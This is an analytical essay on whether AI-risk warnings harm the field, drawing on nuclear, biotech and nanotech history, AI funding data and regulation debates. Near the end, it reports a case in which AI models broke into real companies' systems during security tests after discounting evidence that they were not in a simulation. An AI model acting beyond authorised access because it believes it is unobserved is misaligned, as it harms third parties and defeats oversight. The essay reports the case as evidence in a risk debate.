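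The American nuclear industry was in trouble especially early. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Their earlier blog post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, covered the other causes. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, and then the oil shocks cut this to about 3 percent. Utilities that had planned for rapid growth were left with far more generating capacity than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone who had borrowed billions to build a reactor that would earn nothing for years. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

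Safety rules made nuclear plants more expensive to build, but it is hard to say how much of the added cost was excessive. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 years of American data. Changes in safety rules could explain some of the extra cost, but MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that they were one of numerous causes, along with last-minute design changes to suit local conditions. Some evidence favours Ng. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Local opposition may explain the difference, though the paper calls its findings only suggestive.

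The most detailed evidence on fear comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study of the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy among them added about one reactor a year. After the accident, the rate fell immediately to less than one every two years, and later to almost zero. It fell much less in the non-democracies.

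Makarin and colleagues point out that the number of American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped only after Chernobyl. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered before 1974. Few were left to finish by 1986, so the growth would have ended soon even without Chernobyl.

The study's evidence on lobbying is more useful. American coal companies and their allies had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s, and in 1970 the head of an oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power, but the number of reactors still grew. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies donated more to members of Congress, and for the first time the members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. Newspapers that carried a lot of fossil-fuel advertising increased their anti-nuclear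 coverage more than others did. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power, but did not talk more about other health or safety issues. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown in democracies was greater in those with large fossil-fuel reserves.

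Ng is therefore right that rival industries spread fear of nuclear power, though coal was at least as active as oil. But they had been doing so for three decades, and in this study their money was linked to votes against nuclear power only after the Chernobyl reactor had burned for days and spread fallout over Europe. Russell can fairly say that the accident made the campaign effective.

Most people also learn about a disaster from others. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared Swedish municipalities with different amounts of radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. People in places with more fallout became more opposed to nuclear energy and more likely to vote for the Green Party, and the change in attitudes came from those who followed local media closely. Fallout is invisible, so Swedes who didn't follow the news had little reason to change their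 minds. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an accident from the effect of talk about it.

Ng's claim about deaths is plausible. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn readers not to take the number literally, but even if every victim had lost 40 years, it would mean about eight million early deaths. They could not estimate the benefit of the meltdowns avoided by building fewer reactors. The slowdown may even have made nuclear power more dangerous, because countries that stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents.

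### Reassurance and secrecy

Before the accidents, the nuclear industry's public message was closer to Atkinson's advice. Koomey and Hultman write that Three Mile Island made Americans reconsider nuclear power largely because the industry had assured them that such an accident could not happen in the United States. They count this loss of credibility separately from the cost of the new safety rules, and think it had lasting effects.

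Silence among engineers did more direct harm at Chernobyl. In 1983, engineers at a plant of the same type in Soviet Lithuania noticed that lowering the control rods, which operators do to shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers reported in 1992 that the designers had promised new restrictions but never imposed them, and that the matter had apparently been forgotten. The same effect contributed to the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

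This supports Russell's description of a culture of safety, but it doesn't support every kind of warning. The Chernobyl operators needed a clear instruction about control rods, and the designers could have sent one without alarming the public. Atkinson, who favoured safety research, would not have objected to that. The case for speaking in public therefore has to be that insiders who know about a danger sometimes do nothing until outsiders can see it too. Soviet citizens had no way to put pressure on the designers.

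### Biologists call a halt

Unlike nuclear engineers, who mostly had to explain accidents after they happened, molecular biologists in the 1970s had to decide whether to announce a danger that nobody had yet seen. They had learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

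In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories, who included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, admitted the hazard was only potential. Researchers seem to have observed this voluntary moratorium.

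In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace a voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, issued detailed guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

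A backlash followed within weeks. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued with one another in front of residents. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier kinds of work, which it later extended. It also appointed a board of local people, none of them experts in the field, who questioned scientists for months. The board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

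Congress took up the subject that year. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers promoted the leading bills, which would have made the safety rules binding on companies as well as universities. Kennedy's bill would have put a new national commission in charge. Biologists lobbied hard against this, and new experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than they had first thought. None of the bills became law. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines soon after, which would have been harder if Congress had written them into a statute.

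Watson regretted having signed the letter. He had opposed further restrictions at Asilomar, and he later wrote that there was no evidence of danger and that scientists had frightened the public needlessly. The precautions did hinder research. American rules demanded the strictest containment for human DNA, so in 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for germ warfare research, to try to clone the human insulin gene. They failed, while a rival team working with Genentech succeeded by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

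Berg drew the opposite lesson. He argued in *Nature* in 2008 that Asilomar had earned the public's trust, partly because more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who were free to report and criticise what they heard.

Critics of risk warnings can reasonably cite this history. A warning from respected scientists quickly led to a local ban, and very nearly to a federal law, over a danger that turned out to be small. But the harm was modest and brief. Genetic engineering became a large industry, and Cambridge, which had suspended the research, became one of its main centres.

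The biologists of 1974, like the AI researchers of 2015, worked in a successful young field and warned of a harm nobody had observed, and colleagues complained about the effect on the public. But the biologists could name the experiments that worried them, relatively few laboratories could carry them out, and most of those depended on public grants. They could also test whether weakened bacteria survived in the human gut, and so learn within a few years that they had been too cautious. An alarm about AI, right or wrong, would be harder to act on because the leading laboratories now belong to competing companies, and much harder to call off because no comparable experiment could show that superintelligence in general is safe.

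### "You have scared our children"

The closest match to Ng's complaint about frightened students comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the molecular scale. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers" that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He hoped for enormous benefits but warned that runaway copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a large audience in *Wired* magazine and suggested giving up some lines of research.

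Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible because chemical reactions were too complicated for mechanical fingers to control one atom at a time. He and Drexler argued about this in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003. In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren in Texas, who then wrote essays on nanotechnology. Smalley read thirty of the essays. Nearly half of the students who wrote them assumed that self-copying machines were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried.

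Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Despite the Texas children's fears, federal spending on the field rose from roughly $860 million in 2003 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

Drexler's ideas got very little of the grant money, which went to new materials, electronics and medicine. In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler (2004) accused the field's leaders of shutting out his approach partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. If he was right, the worry that Atkinson later voiced about AI had already shaped nanotechnology.

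The funding totals therefore fit two explanations. Talk of grey goo may never have threatened the budget, or it may have been a threat that Smalley and others averted by persuading legislators that assemblers had nothing to do with the work they were funding. Either way, the AI industry could not easily copy Smalley. No company in 2003 was close to building an assembler, and chemists could disown the idea without giving up anything they were working on, but several leading AI companies now say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

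### A closed conference and a careful letter

People who worried about AI also adapted to the fear of a backlash. The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015, a few weeks after Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. It brought together several dozen researchers from universities and companies and people who studied existential risk. To encourage frank discussion, the organisers admitted no journalists and asked participants not to reveal who had said what. This was the opposite of Berg's policy at Asilomar, but it was sensible given how the press was covering AI risk that winter.

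The conference's open letter was just as careful. It began with recent successes, such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, went on to the benefits, and only then mentioned pitfalls, in half a sentence. Its central request was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly anyone could oppose. An attached list of research priorities started with jobs, the law on self-driving cars and ways to check that software works correctly. The possibility of losing control of a superintelligence came later, among the long-term questions.

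The letter's careful wording worked very well at winning over researchers. LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Hassabis signed it, as did many people who would never have endorsed Musk's remark about a demon. But the wording was vague enough that people could sign in good conscience whether they thought extinction was likely or absurd. The signatures therefore showed that safety research had become respectable, but gave little indication of how dangerous the signatories thought AI was. The careful wording also failed to control the coverage.

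Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who publishes long warnings about AI himself, was still giving similar advice in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices had earlier dominated the discussion of risk, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this had made a backlash against concern about AI inevitable, whereas Atkinson had feared a backlash against AI itself. The backlash Amodei described left the subject polarised and politicians more interested in AI's opportunities. Both concluded that people should discuss the risks soberly. Amodei also thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, so he was not recommending silence.

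### Executives who expect an accident

According to The Economist's *Accelerate like hell* (2026), the heads of AI companies privately feared the kind of accident Russell had described. They worried about a "Chernobyl moment", in which people would blame AI for a deadly or ruinous disaster. In the magazine's view, commercial and political pressure made this more likely. The US government had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models, which gave rival companies a reason to be less cautious.

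Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, preferred to compare AI with the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in 1937. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, quotes him as saying that the disaster "destroyed global interest in airships", and that AI ran a real risk of a similar moment. However, aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by then, much as slowing demand and high costs were already hurting nuclear power before its accidents. Passenger aviation has survived many fatal crashes because people wanted to fly and investigators published the causes so that airlines could learn from them. An accident may do most damage to a technology that customers can do without. If so, AI would be more likely than the airship to survive one, at least while so many people and businesses depend on it.

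*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it held such exercises but denied treating the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that when journalists asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, almost all named an engineered pathogen, though the article called this plausible rather than likely.

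The executives have an interest in how others see these fears, since a company that expects to be blamed for a disaster will want to influence the laws that follow. According to Curi, the planning focused on educating members of Congress, so that they would have the industry's proposals at hand after a first catastrophe. But the executives' private fear is still evidence against Atkinson's view of where the danger to the field lies, because they have a great deal of money at stake in public support for AI and they are preparing for an accident.

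Stuart Russell told a conference in Delhi in February 2026 that AI chief executives admitted the risks to him in private but seldom warned the public. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* also reports that he suggested governments might not regulate AI until after a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

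## Did funding for AI fall after the warnings?

Atkinson warned in December 2015 that a continued "negative campaign" could dry up funding for AI research. Warnings about AI risk continued, and by 2023 the heads of leading AI companies were issuing them too. But companies invested about 23 times as much in AI in 2025 as in 2015. The US government, whose money Atkinson was most worried about, also spent several times as much on AI research.

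### Company money

The best long series on AI funding comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It adds up private funding rounds, share offerings, minority stakes and acquisitions around the world. The table below shows these totals alongside US government awards for AI, which Stanford HAI also tracks, and the number of new computer science graduates. The graduate numbers come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

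| Year | Company investment in AI, worldwide ($ billion) | US government awards for AI ($ billion) | New computer science bachelor's graduates, US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.0 | 0.13 | 12,228 |
| 2015 | 25.4 | 0.12 | 15,256 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | 0.14 | 18,954 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 0.27 | 22,343 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 0.49 | 26,709 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 0.81 | 28,527 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 1.24 | 31,835 |
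| 2021 | 360.7 | 2.44 | 33,059 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 4.00 | 35,666 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 4.87 | – |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 5.85 | – |
| 2025 | 581.7 | – | – |

Not all of the company money pays for research. Acquisitions made up $214 billion of the total for 2025, and that money goes to the previous owners of the companies being bought. Private funding rounds, which give young companies money to spend, came to $345 billion that year, more than twice as much as in 2024.

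Company investment in AI fell only once, by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023. Most of the fall came in 2022, before Hinton and other experts signed the statement on extinction, and investment recovered in the two years after they signed it. Even after the fall, it was ten times its 2014 level. The new warnings had been prompted by generative AI, which produces text and images. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, while private investment in AI as a whole shrank.

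Spending on AI has grown far beyond the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in December 2015. In 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on data centres and other equipment, according to Tom's Hardware, or more than $1 billion a day. Not all of it was for AI, but AI was the main reason their spending rose. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October, total as much as $740 billion.

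In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Investors bought them even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known people warning about AI's risks.

### Government money

US government awards for AI were flat from 2014 to 2016 and then rose every year until 2024. The flat years are the only part of the series that fits Atkinson's warning, but the total awarded in those years was so small that a few large awards would have changed the trend.

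Part of the growth after 2016 comes from more research being labeled as AI. Stanford HAI counts an award only from the point where AI first appears in it, and scientists who once avoided the term now have good reason to use it. The government estimated that it spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, roughly nine times what Stanford HAI counted for that year.

Official figures show slower growth. The White House announced around 2018 that unclassified spending on AI research had risen by more than 40 percent since 2015. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's annual account of its computing research, lists about $3.9 billion of AI work in fiscal year 2024 and $4.2 billion in 2025. These figures suggest that federal spending nearly quadrupled in ten years, but this is only a rough estimate because the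 definitions have changed since 2015.

If fear of AI led Congress to cut AI research, the cut would most likely appear in the budget for fiscal year 2024, because Congress settled that budget after the extinction statement. An earlier, narrower count by NITRD, which covers only non-defence research, fell just 5 percent, from $3.1 billion in 2023 to $3.0 billion in 2024. Stanford HAI's count of AI grants rose by about a quarter over the same period.

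University researchers have had much more to fear since 2025. They depend heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the health department, which together provided about four fifths of federal AI grants in 2024. For fiscal year 2026, President Trump's administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research, a third less than the year before. Congress rejected the accompanying plan to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, but the administration proposed nearly the same cut again for 2027. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the NSF would award 2,100 research grants in 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025.

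These proposals come from a government that is enthusiastic about AI but wants to spend less on science, so fear of AI does not explain them. The 2026 request would have cut AI research and federal computing research as a whole by the same proportion, about a third. The 2027 request would cut the NSF's spending on AI by 32 percent, its biology directorate by 72 percent and its engineering directorate by 75 percent. The NSF describes AI as one of two fields of the highest strategic importance to the nation. If Congress ever agreed to such cuts, American universities could have an AI winter during the wider boom.

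The same government is buying AI on a very large scale. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) found that the Department of Defense held AI contracts with a potential value of $90.7 billion, almost 99 percent of the federal total. Potential value is the maximum that could be spent, not the amount spent, and these contracts are not research grants. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Atkinson's picture of politicians afraid to be associated with AI.

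### Students and researchers

The number of computer science graduates in the United States and Canada nearly tripled between 2014 and 2022. The first half of that rise is weak evidence of how the warnings affected students, because most 2018 graduates had chosen the subject by 2014. Students who started after the warnings became famous began to graduate in about 2019, and the number of graduates kept growing.

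Computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell by 11 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The job market is a more ordinary explanation than fear of AI, though the timing also fits Ng's report of frightened school students in 2023. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, which may well lead school-leavers to choose other degrees. Graduate programmes in AI also continued to grow, although students afraid of helping to cause extinction would presumably avoid AI courses first.

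Applications for doctorates in computing have grown too, but CRA, the association of North American computing departments, found that nearly all of the growth came from international students. The rise therefore can't show whether Americans have been put off.

Other measures of interest in AI show the same trend as funding. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Stanford HAI counted about 101,000 attendances at major AI conferences in 2025, including online attendance. More than a quarter were at NeurIPS.

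### What the rise can prove

Funding rose mainly because deep learning worked. Programs that could recognise speech, translate, write and eventually do much of a programmer's job attracted paying customers, and investors followed. Growth on this scale could easily hide some damage from the warnings, so Atkinson's weaker claim of January 2016 might still be true.

A comparison between countries does not suggest that the warnings held back AI investment. Most of the famous warnings came from people in the United States and Britain, and Americans have heard a great deal about them. If the warnings had seriously discouraged investors, American companies should have suffered more than most. But private AI investment in the United States grew by 160 percent in 2025, compared with 32 percent in China and 7 percent in Europe. This is weak evidence, since the United States also has the leading companies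 and the deepest capital markets, and the Chinese figures leave out large state funds.

Funding and interest both grew enormously, so the prediction that warnings would bring on a winter within the decade was wrong. Atkinson's 2015 version of the fear argument was also wrong, since legislators heard the warnings repeatedly and kept funding the research.

The hype argument is harder to refute because it included no date. But if AI was just passing its peak in September 2015, as Ng guessed, that peak was very low, since companies invested only $25 billion that year.

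### Did the warnings bring money in?

Some of the money came because of the warnings. Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared what others might build. Sam Altman, another founder, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company and had helped DeepMind get funded. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that Soares later led, and he is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Donors gave much less than the $1 billion originally pledged. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

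Anthropic's history is similar. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led its $124 million first funding round. People worried about AI thus helped fund two of the companies that later raised the most money.

It is hard to say how much the warnings added to AI funding. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the latest part of the boom, but Google already had much of the technology and would probably have released something similar soon. The warnings may have brought the boom forward by a few years, or hardly at all.

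Funding for safety research also grew, though it remained a very small share of the total. The $10 million that Musk gave in 2015 equaled about 0.04 percent of that year's company investment in AI. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Atkinson had feared that money for controlling AI would continue while other AI funding disappeared, but that other funding grew by hundreds of billions of dollars.

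This is uncomfortable for both sides. Those who warned about AI wanted more caution, but some of them ended up financing a race. Their critics had expected the warnings to drive money away. But if the warnings did attract investors, that is consistent with the early steps of the hype argument.

### The winter that people forecast in 2018

Several commentators thought the disappointment had arrived between 2018 and 2020, for reasons that had little to do with talk of extinction. Popular Science reported in 2018 that the immediate worry was self-driving cars. General Motors was promising one for 2019 and Ford for 2021, and a self-driving Uber had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, calculated that the cars would be safe enough by the early 2020s only if their rate of human intervention fell by over 60 percent a year. It had fallen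 by 20 percent in some years and by less than ten percent in others.

The critics also doubted deep learning. Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, argued that its progress had slowed. A program trained on photographs of house cats could recognise other house cats, but could not apply what it had learned to a lion. In January 2020 the BBC was still asking whether the field was about to enter an AI winter.

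The forecasters were right about the cars, since neither General Motors nor Ford met its date, but wrong about the winter. Company investment more than doubled in 2020 and rose by about another 60 percent in 2021. Systems trained on enormous amounts of text then handled many tasks that nobody had trained them for, which answered much of the complaint about cats and lions.

One broken promise, even a famous and expensive one, was not enough to cause an AI winter while investors could see other uses for the technology, and neither was one fatal accident. The death in Arizona was far less severe than the disasters Russell had in mind, so it is only a weak test of his view that accidents do the most damage to a field.

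### What could cause a winter now?

In 2026 the usual worry is that companies have spent too much. A crash could happen roughly as follows. Companies borrow money and sign long contracts for data centres because they expect their sales to keep growing very fast. Sales then grow more slowly, or competition pushes prices down, and the companies cannot cover their costs. They cancel orders, their suppliers' shares fall, and investors refuse to finance the next round of start-ups. Research inside the companies shrinks too.

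The amounts at stake are large enough to make this plausible. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five big technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly for AI, and that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. According to Fortune, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending. Meeting that commitment would require unusually fast growth. The company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

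Falling prices could make matters worse. CFG cites an OpenAI employee who said the price of using AI models had dropped by 99 percent in 18 months. Low prices attract customers but make it harder for a company to earn back what it spent on its last model.

There are also good reasons to doubt that a crash would become a winter. CFG found inflated valuations and companies that merely attached the word "AI" to their products, but thought the boom differed from earlier technology bubbles because the systems had clearly shown abilities and the leading companies had substantial revenue. Both reasons have become stronger since. Unlike the bust in expert systems, a crash today could ruin investors who overpaid for a technology that works, as happened with many internet companies in 2000, while people kept using the technology.

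Atkinson now takes a similar view, treating a period of disappointment as normal for a new technology. In a 2026 article summarised by ITIF, he compared AI with the internet and expected "a few hiccups" before strong growth. He thought the real danger was bad policy, such as premature taxes and overregulation, rather than a bubble.

A crash of this kind could follow from debt, prices and slow sales alone, but risk warnings might contribute in two ways. Investors who hear that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may pay more for a share of it, although company forecasts of enormous profits are a more direct reason to do so. A government that believed the warnings might also forbid companies to train larger models, which could leave them with data centres they could not fill or pay for and cause funding to collapse.

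## Did the warnings lead to the regulation that researchers feared?

Few if any binding rules on AI between 2015 and 2022 came from warnings of extinction. The first laws that clearly deal with catastrophic risk date from 2024 and 2025, and they mostly require the largest companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. Congress began considering much stricter bills in late 2026. The critics had feared overregulation, meaning rules whose damage to useful research outweighs the harm they prevent. A strict law would not by itself prove them right, because it might prevent a great deal of harm.

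### The advice of 2016

The White House held five public workshops on AI in 2016 and asked for written comments. It received 161, and most commenters who discussed regulation thought that broad regulation of AI research would be a mistake at that time. They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those on car safety. The National Science and Technology Council report that followed, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), largely agreed. It also concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

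The council reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for research on later ones. This makes sense if there is plenty of time, and the council believed that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. With less time, the right policy depends on whether the fears are justified, because a limit on training powerful models is worth having only if they are.

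MIRI, which had warned about AI risk, was hoping for research more than for rules. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the government had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on it.

The Stanford panel reached a similar conclusion that year. According to AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)*, the panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and a self-driving car poses very different risks from a lending program.

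But the panel did not oppose all rules. In AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, it cited a study of privacy law in five countries. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules led companies to focus on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined broader duties with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there hired professional staff and took more responsibility for privacy. The panel hoped regulators would take the American and German approach to AI.

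### Musk and the governors

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reports that Musk called for swift and decisive government intervention.

Roboticists objected to Musk's call for regulation within days. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," Rodney Brooks told an audience at MIT, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, was more worried about people stoking fears of a dystopian future. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) acknowledged in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that other researchers thought regulation might stifle innovation and help foreign companies. They replied that the press had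 overlooked Musk's actual proposal, an agency that would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity" and write rules only once it understood the situation. This was milder than the headlines suggested, though Musk clearly expected rules to follow.

Etzioni wanted to regulate applications of AI but leave research alone. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he opposed rules "hastily cobbled as a knee-jerk response to a popular outcry" that he blamed on alarmists such as Musk. His own proposals included banning AI weapons, requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and holding whoever builds or operates a system legally responsible for it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that superintelligence was too speculative to justify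 slowing a field that was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. *Eyes on AI*, a reply in the same magazine, criticized the Etzionis for making it sound as if AI would need very little regulation, but agreed that existential risk did not justify controls on the whole field.

Musk's appeal had almost no legal effect. The closest it came was a nonbinding 2018 resolution by the California legislature, which endorsed a set of AI principles from a Future of Life Institute conference. The federal government moved the other way. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", as quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* found the guidance reasoned but too relaxed about the damage AI could do.

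Legislators did pass more laws about AI in these years. The number of new laws mentioning AI rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022 in the 127 countries that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) covers. The best-known American rules of the period dealt with harms that people could already see. San Francisco stopped its agencies from using facial recognition, California and Texas restricted faked videos of election candidates, and New York City required employers to check hiring software for bias.

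### Letters and licences

People who warned of AI risk in 2023 asked for much more. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Bengio, Russell and Musk, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Yudkowsky went further, writing in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by air strike. No government adopted that proposal either.

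In May, ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023) asked legislators to pause new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed. Atkinson later told the Senate that fearful speculation about AI was untrue and would "fuel opposition to AI progress", citing the March letter as an example. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) collected the most extreme statements of the period to support a similar complaint.

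The one-sentence statement on extinction, also from May 2023, did not propose any law. But two weeks earlier, one of its signatories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a plan for such licences in September, but Congress did not enact it.

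*High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the year from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, described lawmakers taking "dramatic regulatory steps" amid the doomsaying. The most important American step was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The warnings probably contributed to the order, since it dealt with biological weapons and with models that might escape human control, but it also covered fraud, discrimination and jobs. It had not stopped anybody from training a model by the time President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

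### Ng's case to the Senate

Ng had already attacked licensing in his newsletter, and he made the argument at greater length in late 2023 in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He asked senators to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and he compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but someone could use either to build a dangerous medical device or run machinery in a weapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thought the amount of computing used to train a model was similarly a poor measure of its danger.

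The comparison with a motor works as long as the danger comes from what people do with the machine. It is weaker for a system that gains dangerous abilities as it gets larger, or that acts by itself, for example by breaking into a computer because that would help it finish a job.

Ng also estimated the risk of extinction over the next century. He multiplied three probabilities:

1. a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000);
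2. the other leading systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100);
3. it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

Ng's calculation put the risk at 1 in 10 million. He called it hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the true risk was "vanishingly small". If the risk is that low, hardly any restriction on research would do more good than harm.

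The result depends heavily on the three guesses. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000. The steps may also be connected, because companies train their systems in similar ways, and a fault that corrupts one system could also exist in the systems meant to catch it. Ng's first figure rested partly on the claim that AI systems already knew people wanted them to obey the law. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not. These cases weaken Ng's reason for thinking the first step so unlikely, though they are very far from a decision to wipe out humanity.

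Ng did support some regulation in the statement. He wanted the law to make companies with very large numbers of users disclose more about their systems, and government agencies to get more money to estimate the risks. He also complained that talk of catastrophe could distract Congress from "actually risky AI products". If so, the warnings could lead to too little regulation as well as too much.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

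The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the famous letters. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and mainly addressed product safety, discrimination and surveillance. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are the kind used in chatbots. European governments began adding rules for these models during 2022, and the European Parliament wanted stricter ones after ChatGPT became popular.

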